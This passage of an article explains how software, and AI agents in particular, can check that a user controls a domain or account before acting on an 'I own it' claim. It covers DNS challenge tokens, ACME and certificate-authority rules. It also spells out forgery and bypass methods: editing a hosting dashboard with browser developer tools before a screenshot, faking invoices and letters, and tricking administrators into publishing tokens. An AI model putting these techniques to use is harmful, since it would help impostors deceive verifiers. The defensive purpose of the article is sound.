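# Proof-of-control checks for AI agents acting on ownership claims

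## What it means to prove control of a system

A proof-of-control check tests whether a person can change the website, account or machine they say is theirs. Software does this by inspecting the system itself or querying the company that hosts it, without relying on what the person says. Organisations that issue encryption certificates for websites run such checks millions of times a day. AI agents are programs in which a language model carries out tasks with tools such as a browser or a command line. They now need something similar, because users ask them to act on other systems, and the agent often has only the user's word for who owns them.

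A user might ask an agent to run an intrusive security test on shop.example, an online shop, and add "I own it". In such a test, the agent imitates an attacker by guessing passwords, sending malformed orders and trying to read the customer database. This is ordinary maintenance that many companies pay for if the shop is the user's, but it is a break-in if the shop belongs to a competitor. The agent can't use the user's claim to distinguish the two cases, because the user would make the same claim in both.

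### Identity, ownership, control and permission

"I own it" could be a claim about who the user is, about legal ownership, about a present ability to change the site, or about permission for this particular test. Some of these can easily be true without the others, but people seldom separate them, probably because all four are true of a sole trader who built the shop and runs it alone.

If the user produces a genuine passport, the agent can identify her as, say, Anna Berg, but it still has no evidence connecting her to shop.example.

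Suppose next that she does own the shop, but a web designer set up the hosting account years ago and left with the only password, so she cannot change a single page. She legally owns the shop but does not control its site, and she will fail any sound proof-of-control check until she recovers access. Ownership can also be unclear, because the shop consists of a company, a domain name, a rented server and a store of customer data, which may have different owners. People speak of the "owner" of a domain name, but the CA/Browser Forum's *Latest Baseline Requirements*, the rulebook for issuers of website certificates, more properly calls that party the registrant, meaning the person or organisation that a registrar lists as having the right to control how the name is used.

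Someone can have control, the practical ability to change the target, without having any such right. The web designer has control, and so does a contractor who once managed the shop's domain settings and whose login still works. *Domain Control Validation using DNS* (Sahib, Huque and colleagues, 2026) warns that if an administrator gives someone access to a domain's settings and forgets to revoke it, that person can go on passing new checks. An employee with a password is a subtler example, because the employer deliberately gave them control so that they could update product photographs. That job gives them no authority to commission an attack on the payment page. The paper also notes that in large organisations, whoever deploys one service may have no authority over the domain as a whole.

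Permission can also exist without control. Outside security testers normally have permission to test systems they don't control, and they can be jailed even when that permission is real, as happened in Iowa. In September 2019, Gary DeMercurio and Justin Wynn of the security firm Coalfire entered the Dallas County courthouse at night under a contract with the Iowa Judicial Branch, the state's court system. They set off an alarm and waited for the police. By their own account in *De Mercurio and Wynn's Joint Statement on Settlement with Dallas County* (De Mercurio and Wynn, 2026), six deputies and officers verified their identities and authorization and told them they were free to go. Then the sheriff arrived and had them jailed. According to Reason's *Brickbat* (2026), he maintained that he controlled the courthouse and only he could authorize such work. Prosecutors later dropped the charges.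 The two men sued and settled in January 2026. They received $600,000, according to a statement for their side, *Settlement in DeMercurio and Wynn v. Dallas County and Chad Leonard* (Diaz, 2026).

The two sides disagreed about who could give permission, not about anyone's identity, and because they settled, no court ruled on that question. They also disagreed about what the permission covered. Krebs on Security's *Iowa Prosecutors Drop Charges Against Men Hired to Test Their Security* (2020) reported that the contract barred the testers from forcing doors open or trying to subvert alarms. The men had found a door unlocked, let it lock, and then worked the lock from outside with a plastic cutting board. The Judicial Branch, which had hired them, later said its agreement "did not intend, or anticipate" forced entry, according to SC Magazine's *Burglary charges dropped against Coalfire pen testers*.

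A plain yes from the user doesn't establish who can give permission or which acts it covers. At shop.example, the company that rents out the server may forbid intrusive tests even if the shopkeeper wants them. The shopkeeper may be happy for the agent to look for weak passwords but appalled if it downloads the customer list to prove that it could.

### The systems that the checks use

Software can test control more directly than the other three, because control leaves traces that anyone can observe from outside.

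The Domain Name System (DNS) is the internet's public directory. A browser uses it to look up the numerical address of the server for a domain such as shop.example. Whoever manages a domain publishes entries for it, called records, which anyone can look up. One type, the TXT record, holds free text. Browsers do not need it to find a site, so it is a convenient place to leave a message for other software. Adding a TXT record under shop.example requires access to the account used to manage the domain's records, usually at the registrar or a specialist DNS company.

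A web server is a program that answers requests for pages and files. A browser uses a protocol called HTTP to request a path, such as /lamps/red.html, and the server returns what it has for that path. To put a new file at a chosen path, someone needs access to the server or to the software that manages the site's content. An agency that edits the shop's pages may have this access but no access to its DNS records, while the contractor with the old login has access to the DNS records but not to the server or the content software.

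A certificate is an electronic document that ties a name such as shop.example to a cryptographic key. A browser checks the certificate when it opens an encrypted connection, so that a customer's card number goes to the shop and not to an impostor on the same network. Organisations called certificate authorities issue certificates, and they must first confirm that the applicant controls the name.

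Users of a large email or code-hosting service cannot add records to that service's domain, so they usually prove control of an account through OAuth, a protocol that lets a person give an application access to an account without sharing the password. The application sends the user to the provider's own sign-in page, and the provider shows which permissions the application wants. These permissions are called OAuth scopes, and one might allow reading mail but not sending it. If the user agrees, the provider issues the application a credential limited to those permissions. The application then has confirmation from the provider, rather than from the user, that someone able to sign in to the account agreed to the request.

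### Challenge and response

For domains and websites, nearly all the checks follow one scheme. The software that carries it out is the verifier. At shop.example the exchange could run like this:

1. The user names the domain. The verifier draws a long random value, the challenge token, and stores it together with the user's account and the name shop.example.
2. The verifier tells the user to publish the token in a TXT record at an agreed place, for example _agent-challenge.shop.example.
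3. The user adds the record, or asks whoever manages the domain to do so.
4. The verifier looks up that name in the DNS for itself and compares what it finds with what it stored.

A screenshot of the new record would be user-supplied evidence, and the verifier would not use it.

The token did not exist until the verifier generated it, so nobody could have published it earlier, and the verifier gave it to one user. If it then appears where only someone who manages the domain can write, the natural explanation is that the user can write there or can get somebody else to. Sahib and colleagues write that security depends on the "causal relationship" between the issuing of a specific challenge and its appearance at a specified place in the DNS. Their document is version 13, from June 2026, of a draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body that writes the internet's technical standards.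 They intend it as a statement of best current practice, but the IETF has not yet approved it.

A challenge token published in a DNS record is public from the moment the record exists, but unlike a password, it doesn't have to stay secret to be good evidence. A stranger who copies the token from shop.example into another domain's records gains nothing, because the verifier issued it for shop.example alone. The stranger also can't use the token from a different account, provided that the verifier recorded which user received it.

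*Automatic Certificate Management Environment (ACME)* (Barnes, Hoffman-Andrews and colleagues, 2019) sets out the protocol by which certificate authorities check control of a domain name and issue certificates automatically. Anyone who completes a challenge must control the name and hold the private key of the account that responds to the challenge. If a verifier checked only the name, an attacker could wait for the person who controls the domain to publish a token and then claim the result.

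The causal argument also fails if a match can happen by accident. Suppose a verifier issues four-digit codes, and a code from an earlier check is still in the records of shop.example. An attacker who cannot change those records can keep requesting new challenges until the verifier draws the same code. This takes 10,000 requests on average, which a program can easily make. Barnes and colleagues therefore require at least 128 bits of randomness in the token, or about 3.4 × 10^38 possible values. The CA/Browser Forum requires at least 112 bits, or about 5 × 10^33 values. Either minimum makes an accidental match too unlikely to be a practical concern.

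Long tokens do not protect against a forged reply, because the verifier gives the token to the person whose claim is in doubt. If that person can tamper with the network's answers, the token can appear to be in the shop's records even though nobody put it there.

Deception is harder to rule out because it leaves the causal chain intact. Suppose an attacker requests a test of shop.example, receives a token, and tells the shop's administrator that a newsletter service needs this record. The administrator publishes it. The token appeared because the verifier issued it, as the principle requires, but the attacker does not control shop.example. Sahib and colleagues describe a similar trick, in which a dishonest service passes off another service's challenge as its own. Their remedy is a record name that clearly identifies the service it is for, so that the administrator might notice the deception.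 An agent's verifier would do well to also include "security-test" or a similarly alarming term in the name.

The user can also put the token somewhere other than the DNS, such as in a file on the web server. The check then shows that the user can change what the site serves, which is a slightly different kind of control. Barnes and colleagues acknowledge that different challenges prove "different aspects of control". A successful check also shows control only at the moment the token appeared. A week later, the contractor may have lost the login, or the shop may have changed hands.

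### The certificate authorities' experience

Certificate authorities have long faced a narrower version of the agent's problem. If a stranger requests a certificate for shop.example, issuing it wrongly can help an impostor pose as the shop. Let's Encrypt's *How It Works* describes a procedure for checking control of the domain. The applicant's software requests a challenge, completes it by a step such as creating a file at a given path, and reports that it is ready. The authority then checks for the file from several places on the internet at once.

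Let's Encrypt, run by the nonprofit ISRG, is the largest certificate authority by certificates issued. ISRG's *10 years* (2025) reports that Let's Encrypt frequently issues ten million certificates a day. The number of websites it serves rose from 492 million to 762 million in one year, according to ISRG's *EOY letter 2025* (2025). Each certificate relies on a control check, either a new one or a recent one that the authority may reuse.

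The CA/Browser Forum, a voluntary association of certificate authorities and browser makers, writes the common rules for these checks. The rules bind the authorities because browser makers adopt and enforce them. The first version took effect in July 2012 and version 2.2.8 in June 2026, and the changes between them make the document more useful to a builder than a new design would be. It lists twenty-two numbered methods for checking control of a domain. The forum has already barred ten of them and will bar five more by March 2028. Six of the remaining seven take their evidence from the domain's own DNS records or server, and only an authority that is the domain's registrar, or is affiliated with it, can use the seventh. This is the most tested body of practice available, because a weak method at a single authority can expose websites everywhere, which has given attackers a strong reason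 to look for one.

It covers domain names and internet addresses, but not mailboxes or code repositories. Control is also only one of the things it requires an authority to check. If a certificate will name an organisation, the authority must confirm that organisation's identity from a source such as a government agency. It must then confirm the request using a phone number or address that it verified through someone other than the applicant. An organisation may also list in writing who can request certificates on its behalf, and the authority must reject requests from anyone else, which comes close to checking permission.

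Most certificates are issued without those extra steps. Barnes and colleagues note that by far the most common type requires only that the requester have "effective control" of the domain. But Barnes and colleagues, Sahib and colleagues, and the CA/Browser Forum all sometimes write "ownership" where the procedure can show only control. A builder who takes the word literally will believe that a check has established more than it has.

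Proof of control is reasonably sufficient for a basic certificate, which does little more than tie a key to a name, but an agent needs more than that before running an intrusive test. A contractor with a login the shop forgot to revoke could publish the token at shop.example and obtain a certificate by the ordinary procedure. From the same token, the agent would learn that the contractor can change the shop's records. It would still need permission to attack the payment page from someone entitled to give it.

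## Screenshots, letters and email replies as evidence

When an agent asks a user to back up the claim "I own shop.example", the user will probably send whatever is easiest to provide, such as a screenshot of the hosting dashboard, an invoice from the registrar, a letter on company paper, a forwarded email or a few lines copied from a command window. An honest user can produce this user-supplied evidence in minutes, but an impostor often can too. Evidence helps only to the extent that it is harder for impostors to produce than for honest users.

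### What a forger needs

Pasted console output is the easiest evidence to fake. A user who can log in to the shop's server might run a command that lists its files and paste the result into the chat. But the result is plain text, so a forger needs only a rough idea of what it should look like, which any language model can supply, including the one that runs the agent.

A forger can alter a page before taking a screenshot of it. Every major desktop browser includes developer tools that can change the page on screen. Suppose the shop uses a hosting company that anyone can join. The forger opens an account there, adds a domain of their own and goes to the dashboard. They right-click the domain's name, choose "Inspect", double-click the text in the panel and type "shop.example" over it. The browser then shows the new name in the hosting company's own typeface and colours. The change exists only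 in that browser and disappears when the page reloads, but it remains in the screenshot.

Someone can change the hosting company's page in their browser and then take a screenshot. Software that looks for signs of image editing will find nothing, because the image itself hasn't been edited. A live screen share isn't much better, because a browser extension can make the same change every time the page loads.

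A forger can fake an invoice by buying a cheap domain from the same registrar and changing one line of the PDF invoice. Even a genuine invoice shows only that the registrar billed somebody for the domain on a certain date. Anna Berg owns the shop, but if her web designer registered shop.example years ago and passed on the cost, only the designer has the invoice.

Forging an authorization letter requires a logo from the shop's website, a director's name from a public company register and a made-up signature, since the agent has no specimen to compare it with. The one merit of letters is that they address permission. Unlike a DNS record, a genuine letter can name the person who allows the test, the dates and the methods that are off limits. The agent's operator can treat the letter as a detailed claim and confirm it with the company, using contact details that did not come from the user.

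When a user forwards an email, the mail program usually copies the sender's name, the date and the wording into a new message, where the user can edit them before sending.

### How well people and software spot forged documents

Forging a document used to take some skill with image software. *Detect Any AI Counterfeited Text Image*, a paper from the 2026 computer vision conference CVPR, notes that AI models can now generate realistic text images "of any type effortlessly".

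*Can Loan Processors and Underwriters Spot AI-Edited Statements?* (Ren, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of three freelancers with experience in underwriting or loan processing. The researchers used 47 genuine bank statements, pay stubs, tax forms and similar PDFs belonging to one member of their team. AI coding agents replaced that person's name, address and identifying numbers with those of three fictitious loan applicants, but left the amounts, dates and layout unchanged. Each freelancer reviewed one applicant's package. They knew the work was for research, but did not know that anyone had altered the files.

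The reviewers returned 132 judgements, all on forged files, and marked 115 of the files clear. They gave a reason that the researchers could trace to an actual edit in only 14 judgements (10.6%). All 14 reasons were mismatched numbers, such as an account number that differed between two parts of a statement. The editing process had introduced these mismatches, and the researchers knowingly left them in. On the 31 files where the researchers found no mismatch, the reviewers raised no valid concern. They complained that some statements looked cropped or had inconsistent backgrounds, but the genuine statements have the same shading and layout.

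Three reviewers are far too few to give a general detection rate. The packages contained no genuine files, so the study can't show how often the reviewers would have raised false alarms. It also comes from Scam.ai, a company that sells fraud detection. Still, when the reviewers succeeded, they did so by comparing numbers, and a one-page invoice for a domain gives a reviewer very little to compare.

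In a larger test with similarly poor results, researchers used the image model GPT-Image-2 to forge more than 3,000 receipts and business forms, according to ChannelNews' *AI Can Fake Receipts In Seconds But Can’t Detect Them, Researchers Warn*. People identified the fakes correctly 50.1% of the time, about the same as guessing. Two forensic programs, TruFor and DocTamper, scored 0.599 and 0.585, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. GPT-Image-2 itself classified nearly 85% of the fakes as genuine, so a builder should not expect much from asking a model whether a document looks real.

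Some sources are less pessimistic. A commentator in an article by ICAEW, a professional body for accountants, had "yet to see an AI‑generated receipt that would genuinely fool me", but this is weak evidence because people don't notice the forgeries that do fool them. *Venus-DeFakerOne* (2026) provides better evidence. Its detector reached 95.77% accuracy on a benchmark of GPT-Image-2 pictures, though the benchmark was not specific to documents. Vinogradov (2026), in *Can Generative Models Actually Forge Realistic Identity Documents?*, found that publicly available image models could imitate the surface of identity documents but not their structural and forensic features, and concluded that the risk may be overestimated. That is reassuring for passports, which have security features an examiner can check, but not for dashboards or invoices, which have none. Even a perfect detector of AI images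 would also miss the altered dashboard, because it was made without AI.

### What a screenshot and a DNS check are worth

The following numbers are assumptions chosen to illustrate the difference between weak and strong evidence. Suppose 10,000 users each claim to control a website, of whom 9,000 are honest and 1,000 are impostors. If asked for a screenshot of the dashboard, 95% of the honest users and 80% of the impostors produce a convincing one. If asked to publish a challenge token in the DNS, 90% of the honest users pass, and so do 0.1% of the impostors, perhaps by tricking an administrator.

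| What the user does | Honest users | Impostors | Chance that such a user has control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Produces a screenshot | 8,550 | 800 | 91.4% |
| Passes the DNS check | 8,100 | 1 | 99.99% |
| Fails the DNS check | 900 | 999 | 47.4% |

The screenshot barely raises the estimated probability of control from its starting point of 90%. Honest users are about 1.19 times (0.95 / 0.80) as likely as impostors to produce one, but 900 times as likely to pass the DNS check. Multiplying the starting odds by this figure, called the likelihood ratio, gives the new odds. The odds of control start at 9 to 1 and rise to about 10.7 to 1 after a screenshot, or 8,100 to 1 after a DNS pass.

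A starting point of 90% may be too high for intrusive tests, which attract more people with bad intentions. If only half of the users had control, a screenshot would raise the chance from 50% to 54%, while passing the DNS check would still raise it to 99.9%. A builder who doesn't know how many impostors to expect can therefore still use the DNS result. That result depends mainly on the assumed 0.1% chance that an impostor passes, and much of the engineering in a good check goes into keeping that number low.

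Collecting more documents adds little evidence, because an impostor who has forged a screenshot will probably forge an invoice as well.

A failed check lowers the chance that the user has control from 90% to about 47%, so nearly half of the users who fail are honest. Usually they put the record under the wrong name, lost a character when copying the token, or are waiting for an IT department that makes all DNS changes. Some can change the website but not its DNS. The example also leaves out people like Anna Berg, who can't change her shop's site but isn't lying when she calls it hers. Failure is therefore weak evidence of dishonesty, but it is a good reason not to start an intrusive test. The agent can report what the lookup returned and offer another check.

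That other check should not be a screenshot. If the same percentages hold among users who have failed, 855 honest users and 799 impostors would produce a screenshot, which raises the share of honest users from 47% to about 52%. Impostors would also soon learn to fail the first check on purpose.

### How certificate authorities gave up weaker evidence

Certificate authorities once accepted letters too. The early rules let an authority rely on a "Domain Authorization Document", which had to show that it came from the domain's registrant or from the registrar listed in WHOIS, a public directory of domain registrations (CA/Browser Forum, 2012). In practice, attorneys and accountants could write letters asserting who owned a domain, according to The SSL Store's *CAB Forum bans WHOIS, Legal Opinions for Domain Validation*. Authorities could also use "any other method" if they argued that it was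 at least as secure as a listed one.

The forum voted to remove the open-ended option in August 2016, and its rulebook now lists "Any Other Method" as retired. In February 2018 it voted to retire two more methods from that August, one that used Domain Authorization Documents and one that compared the applicant with the registered contact. The CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot 218* (2018) explained that both could be completed "solely based on an applicant's own assertions". Fourteen certificate authorities voted for it, four voted against and four abstained. GlobalSign voted in favour, although it often used the comparison method. In a reply to Hollebeek (2018), in *Voting begins*, its representative called the company's own approach solid but accepted that the method lacked direct contact with the registrant.

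Tim Hollebeek of the certificate authority DigiCert, who proposed the ballot, wrote in *Ballot 218 version 2* (2018) that an authority could check ownership instead of control, but that then "you have to actually validate ownership, or you have validated nothing at all". Similarly, an agent that accepts a letter has usually tested neither ownership nor control.

The CA/Browser Forum still lets a certificate authority confirm an organisation's identity with an attestation letter, and its address with a utility bill or bank statement that the authority has inspected for alteration. Bank statements were among the files that got past the reviewers in Ren and colleagues' study. A forged bill does limited damage here, because the applicant must still pass a separate check of control over the domain.

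Other old methods looked sounder because the authority itself emailed a random value to the domain's contact address in WHOIS and waited for someone to return it. This works only if the address is right. In 2024 researchers at the security company watchTowr found that the registry for names ending in .mobi had moved its WHOIS server years earlier and that the old server's domain had expired. They bought the domain for about $20 and set up their own server on it. Within days, more than 135,000 systems had queried it, according to their report *We Spent $20 To Achieve RCE*.

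GlobalSign was one of the organisations still using the old server. When the researchers began to request a certificate for microsoft.mobi, GlobalSign offered to send the confirmation message to watchTowr's own email address. GlobalSign would have sent the random value to the wrong people, however long and unguessable it was. The researchers stopped before obtaining a certificate. Bonjean reported for the company in *GlobalSign* that it saw no signs at that stage that it had issued any certificates wrongly.

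The CA/Browser Forum responded in November 2024 with *Ballot SC080v3*. From 15 July 2025, authorities could no longer issue certificates based on emails, calls or letters to these registered contacts.

Some email and phone methods remained allowed because they find the contact in another way. For instance, an authority can email a random value to admin@shop.example or webmaster@shop.example, or to an address that the domain's administrator has published in the DNS. In November 2025 the forum adopted a ballot to phase these methods out too, and it has discouraged them since March 2026. The phone methods and messages to the registered contact for an internet address end on 15 March 2027, and the email methods for domain names end on 15 March 2028.

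The CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC-090* (2025) argues mainly that these methods have a "weak binding" to the domain. Someone who returns the value has shown that they can read a mailbox or answer a phone, but not that they can change the DNS records or the website. At shop.example, the person reading webmaster@shop.example might be a temporary assistant who handles customer complaints. The ballot also points out that email relies on more intermediaries than a direct lookup does. An attacker can break into the mailbox or divert traffic on its way to the mail server, even if the authority has looked up the correct address from several places on the internet. Similarly, an attacker may persuade a phone company to move a number to another SIM card.

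All 27 certificate authorities that voted were in favour, and so were all three browser makers. The objection in the public discussion, which Dickson (2025) opened with *Discussion Period Begins*, came from Mark Gamache, a self-described interested party. His employer, a large company built from many mergers, sometimes fell back on email, and he thought a domain's owner should be free to accept the extra risk. His stronger, technical argument was that nearly every DNS company lets customers recover a lost password by email, so an attacker who can read the right mailbox may be able to change the DNS anyway.

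Chris Clements of Google replied that a wrongly issued certificate endangers the public as well as the domain's owner, so the owner should not be the one to accept the risk. On the technical point, Aaron Gable replied that a person who has stolen the DNS login does control the domain, so passing the check is "expected and correct". Gable is right about what the check measures, but Gamache may still be right about how an attacker could gain that control. An agent's user likewise shouldn't get to choose a weak check, because a wrongly authorised test harms the shop's customers as well as the shop. Even a sound DNS check may be only as safe as the mailbox tied to the DNS account.

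### User-supplied evidence that software can verify

Some evidence remains reliable even when the user relays it, because it is cryptographically signed. The signer uses a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. If the check succeeds, the holder of the private key signed exactly this content. The verifier still has to know whose key it is and what the content proves.

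Many mail servers sign outgoing messages using DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM). The signature covers the body and selected header lines, such as the sender and subject, and the sending domain publishes its public key in the DNS. The user must provide the complete original message as a file, because ordinary forwarding discards or breaks the signature. The verifier then fetches the key, checks the signature and confirms that the signing domain matches the sender's address. A valid result shows that a server with that domain's key sent the signed text and that nobody has changed it since.

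A valid DKIM signature can make an email real evidence, even of permission. For example, a signed message from the managing director's address at shop.example might name the user, the test and the dates. But DKIM identifies a domain, not a person, so the verifier relies on the shop's mail system to stop one employee from writing in another's name. The signature also doesn't show that the user was the intended recipient, because a copy of the email file also verifies. Automatic notifications need particular care. If a service lets customers choose an account name and repeats it in its emails, an impostor can choose a name that reads like a confirmation of ownership, and the service will sign the email containing it.

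Photographs and other files can come with Content Credentials, which are signed records of which camera or program produced a file and any later edits. The standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). A valid record shows that the signer vouched for that history and that the file still matches it. The picture can still mislead, because a phone could attach valid credentials to a photograph of a laptop displaying the altered dashboard. Missing credentials mean little, because most screenshot tools don't add them and many websites strip them out. Credentials are more useful for catching a careless forger, when they identify an image generator as the source of a supposed photograph.

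A signature from a known key works well for software projects. Suppose a user asks an agent to change a code repository and says that they maintain it. If the project's past releases are all signed with one key, the verifier can issue a fresh challenge token and ask the user to sign it with that key. A valid signature shows that the user holds the key now. The verifier must take the public key from the project's own history, because the user could have just created a key supplied with the signature. The signed text should also name the repository and the task, so that an impostor can't easily get the real maintainer to sign it for some other purpose. The signature doesn't show that the user can still change the code, since a former maintainer may have kept the key after losing access.

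TLSNotary guards against an altered dashboard. An ordinary encrypted connection gives the user no proof to show others, because the browser and the website share the same secret keys, which the user could use to fabricate a record of the session. With TLSNotary, the verifier, or a notary that the verifier trusts, holds a share of the keys and carries out the encryption together with the user's software, so the user can't invent a reply from the website. The website handles this as a normal connection and doesn't need to cooperate. Afterwards the user can reveal one part of the reply, such as the line that lists shop.example, and keep the rest private.

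A valid proof shows that a server with the hosting company's certificate sent that text during that session. Editing the page with developer tools no longer helps a forger, because the proof covers the data as it arrived, before the browser displayed it. The verifier still has to know what the text means, because a listed domain may not be under the user's control. Some hosting companies let anyone add a domain to an account and mark it as pending until they prove control, and others show domains to staff who can't change them. If an outside notary took part, it could collude with the user. When the hosting company lets an application query an account with the user's consent, the agent can usually get a clearer answer that way, with a much simpler setup.

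## Checking control of a domain through a DNS record

Many of the ways to fool a DNS check exploit small omissions, such as failing to store which user received which token.

### The procedure

1. Normalise the domain name. A user might type "https://Shop.Example/checkout" or paste the name with a dot at the end. The verifier reduces both to shop.example and uses that form from then on, including when it decides what the agent may touch. It converts names with letters outside the English alphabet to their ASCII form, so bücher.example becomes xn--bcher-kva.example. This exposes lookalikes, because a name with a Cyrillic "о" can look exactly like shop.example on screen, but its ASCII form begins with "xn--". The verifier should also refuse names such as co.uk, under which the public registers domains. Sahib and colleagues suggest finding these with the Public Suffix List, which volunteers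 maintain.

2. Issue a random challenge token. The verifier draws at least 16 bytes from the operating system's cryptographic random generator. The agent's language model should not make up the token, because model output is more predictable than it looks.

3. Tie the token to one user and one domain. The verifier stores it with the user's account, the normalised name, the purpose of the check and the time at which the token expires.

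4. Tell the user the exact record to add, with the type, name and value ready to copy. Many DNS control panels append the domain to whatever the user enters as the name, so someone who pastes the full name may create a record ending in shop.example.shop.example. The user should receive the instructions over a connection that outsiders can't alter, since an attacker could otherwise substitute a token of their own.

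5. Query for the record. When the user reports that it is in place, the verifier looks up the TXT records at exactly that name.

6. Compare the result with the stored token. A TXT record can hold its text in several pieces, which the verifier joins first. If there are several records at the name, one exact match is enough. The match must be with the token issued to this user for this domain. If the verifier accepts any token it has ever issued, one user's record can pass another user's check.

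7. Record the result, including the user, the domain, the purpose, the name queried, the value found, the servers that answered and the time. Anyone who reviews the check later will need more than the word "verified".

8. Have the record removed. The verifier marks the token as used and tells the user that it is safe to delete the record.

### A sample record

Suppose an imaginary agent service called Lantern needs to check control of shop.example before an intrusive test. It could ask for this record:

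```
_intrusive-test._lantern-challenge.shop.example. 300 IN TXT
    "token=9f2c4e81b7d05a3366e1c8f40b9a7d52 expiry=2026-12-12"
```

| Part | Meaning |
|---|---|
| _intrusive-test | The purpose for which Lantern will accept the record |
| _lantern-challenge | The service that issued the token |
| shop.example. | The domain being checked; the last dot marks the end of the full name |
| 300 | The time to live (TTL), which is how many seconds other DNS servers may keep a copy |
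| IN | The internet class, which almost all DNS records have |
| TXT | The record type, free text |
| token=… | The challenge token, 128 random bits written as 32 hexadecimal digits |
| expiry=… | The date after which the administrator can safely delete the record |

The layout follows the recommendations of Sahib and colleagues. The record's name includes underscores, which the names of ordinary internet hosts can't contain. The record therefore can't clash with an existing website, and Lantern can't use the name to run its own website within the shop's domain.

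The expiry date helps administrators decide which records they can delete. *Domain Verification using DNS*, written by a co-author of the draft, shows what happens without such dates. A lookup of the TXT records at twitter.com returned many old verification values from Canva, Google, Loom, Miro and others, including one that named no service. Administrators can't tell which of these a service still checks, and deleting the wrong one might cut off something the company uses, so they leave them all in place.

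The twitter.com records also show why a check should have its own label. They were all at the domain itself, and the DNS returns every TXT record at a name together. The reply was too large for the usual transport, so the lookup program had to retry over TCP, which some networks handle badly. If each check has its own label, the verifier receives only its own records. The shop can also let an employee add records under that label without giving them control of the rest of the domain.

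Services have not settled on one format. Sahib, Huque and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Domain Control Validation Techniques using DNS*, catalogue the methods that services publicly document. The survey is an individual draft from July 2026 and makes no recommendations. Its generic example is an 18-digit number at the bare domain, with nothing to identify the service that asked for it. These are some of the named services, with shop.example filled in:

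| Service | Where the TXT record goes | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Google Workspace | shop.example | "google-site-verification=" and 43 more characters |
| GitHub | _github-challenge-ORGANIZATION.shop.example | A string that expires in 7 days |
| Let's Encrypt | _acme-challenge.shop.example | A value computed from a random token |
| Public Suffix List | _psl.shop.example | The web address of the request to list the domain |
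| AT Protocol (social media) | _atproto.shop.example | The identifier of a user's account |

GitHub's label includes the name of the organisation that will benefit, which gives an administrator one more chance to notice a mistake. Records for the Public Suffix List and the AT Protocol link the domain to a particular request or account instead of using a random token, so an attacker gains nothing from a record that identifies someone else's request or account. But a record that identifies only an account could be years old. An agent about to attack a payment page needs more recent evidence, such as a record containing a new random token.

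### How ACME computes the value

In ACME's DNS check, dns-01, the user's software publishes a value computed from the token and the user's account key. Each ACME account has a key pair, and the software signs its requests with the private key. Barnes and colleagues define the computation, which amounts to this:

```
thumbprint        = base64url( SHA-256( account public key ) )
key authorization = token + "." + thumbprint
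TXT value         = base64url( SHA-256( key authorization ) )
```

The hash function SHA-256 turns any input into 256 bits that serve as a fingerprint, because nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same result. Base64url encodes those bits as letters, digits, hyphens and underscores. In the standard's example, the key authorization has 87 characters (43 for the token, one for the dot and 43 for the thumbprint), and the published value has 43. The authority knows the token and the public key, so it repeats the computation and looks for a TXT record with the same value.

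Both sides must hash exactly the same bytes. One programmer, misled by the standard's original wording, removed leading zeros from the two numbers that make up an elliptic-curve public key. About 1 in 128 keys then produced the wrong thumbprint, which is rare enough that a developer's own tests could miss the error. A verified correction to the standard, included in a later rendering of Barnes and colleagues, adds an instruction to keep those zeros.

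The account key protects against an attacker who sits between the user and the authority. Barnes and colleagues give the example of an outside company that relays the authority's web traffic. If the check used a token alone, the attacker could block the user's request and send the same request from its own account. The authority would then issue a token to the attacker, who would pass it on to the user. The user, who is expecting a token, would publish it, and the authority would find it and credit shop.example to the attacker.

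With dns-01, the user's software combines the same token with the thumbprint of key A, while the authority checks for a value made with the thumbprint of key B. The values differ, so the check fails. The attacker could compute the right value for B but can't get it into the shop's DNS, because the user's software doesn't accept finished values from anyone else.

An agent's verifier gets this protection only if its users also have keys and software to do the computation. If Lantern's users copy a finished value from a chat window, an attacker in the middle can replace it with one made for the attacker's account. Hashing an account number into the value on Lantern's server wouldn't help, because the user couldn't check it. Lantern would depend on the encrypted connection that delivers the instructions to a logged-in user. That is a reasonable choice for most services, but copying ACME's formula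 doesn't by itself provide ACME's protection.

### Short, reused and shared tokens

Barnes and colleagues require the token to have 128 bits of randomness, or entropy, so a single guess succeeds with a probability of 1 in 2^128, or about 3 × 10^-39. An attacker who made a billion guesses a second for a hundred years would have roughly one chance in 10^20 of succeeding. The randomness must also come from the authority, because an attacker who could influence the choice of token might steer it towards one that the domain's real administrator had answered before.

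Sahib and colleagues used to require 128 bits too. Erik Nygren (2026), a co-author, announced that version 11 of the draft had replaced the figure with less specific guidance, which is now to use enough entropy to guarantee uniqueness. This is defensible because an attacker who hopes to match an old record needs a new challenge from the verifier for every attempt. The 18-digit number in the survey has at most about 60 bits of entropy, but at a thousand challenges a second, an attacker would still need about 30 million years on average to draw a particular number. However, a longer token is no more work for the user to copy and paste, and its security doesn't depend on the verifier limiting requests.

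A long token can still be predictable. Content delivery networks (CDNs) are companies that serve copies of their customers' websites from many locations. A CDN typically gives each customer a random-looking name, and the customer points their domain to it with a CNAME record, which makes one DNS name an alias of another. *Detecting and Measuring Security Implications of Entangled Domain Verification in CDN* (2024) reports that two CDNs, Kuocai and Yundun, derived that name from the customer's domain, so two accounts that entered the same domain received the same name. If a customer left without deleting the CNAME record, an attacker could open an account, enter the customer's domain and take over its web address, because the old record already pointed to the name the attacker received and so passed the check.

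The researchers found a different mistake at a third company, KuaikuaiCloud. Once one account had verified a domain, another account could claim it too, because the company tied the result to the domain rather than to the user. All three companies acknowledged the problems and were working on fixes. An agent service could easily repeat KuaikuaiCloud's mistake by keeping a list of "verified domains". If Anna Berg passes the check for shop.example on Monday, the service must not treat a stranger who names shop.example on Tuesday as verified.

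The stranger might also be the domain's new owner, who is entitled to pass their own check. Sahib and colleagues warn that even then, the service shouldn't give them whatever the previous user stored under that domain. For a security-testing agent, that data could include a full list of the weaknesses in Anna's other systems.

Faulty checks were common among hosting services. *Can I Take Your Subdomain?* (2020) reports flaws in domain verification at 17 of the 21 services that the researchers could test. APNIC's *Unravelling the threat of hosting-based domain takeovers* (2024) reports that a study run from December 2021 to July 2022 identified 165 hosting services and found 65 vulnerable to takeovers of customers' domains. The researchers in that study recommended one-time tokens in TXT records. Many of the vulnerable services had checked only that a domain pointed to the right place, even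 though they had paying customers and a clear motive to verify control properly. These figures are therefore weak evidence of how often a proper token check fails.

### The relay problem

Even if a check has none of these faults, an attacker can get the shop's administrator to publish Lantern's token by saying that a newsletter service needs it. Sahib and colleagues call this service confusion. ACME's account key doesn't prevent it, because the attacker can compute the value for their own account and send it to the administrator.

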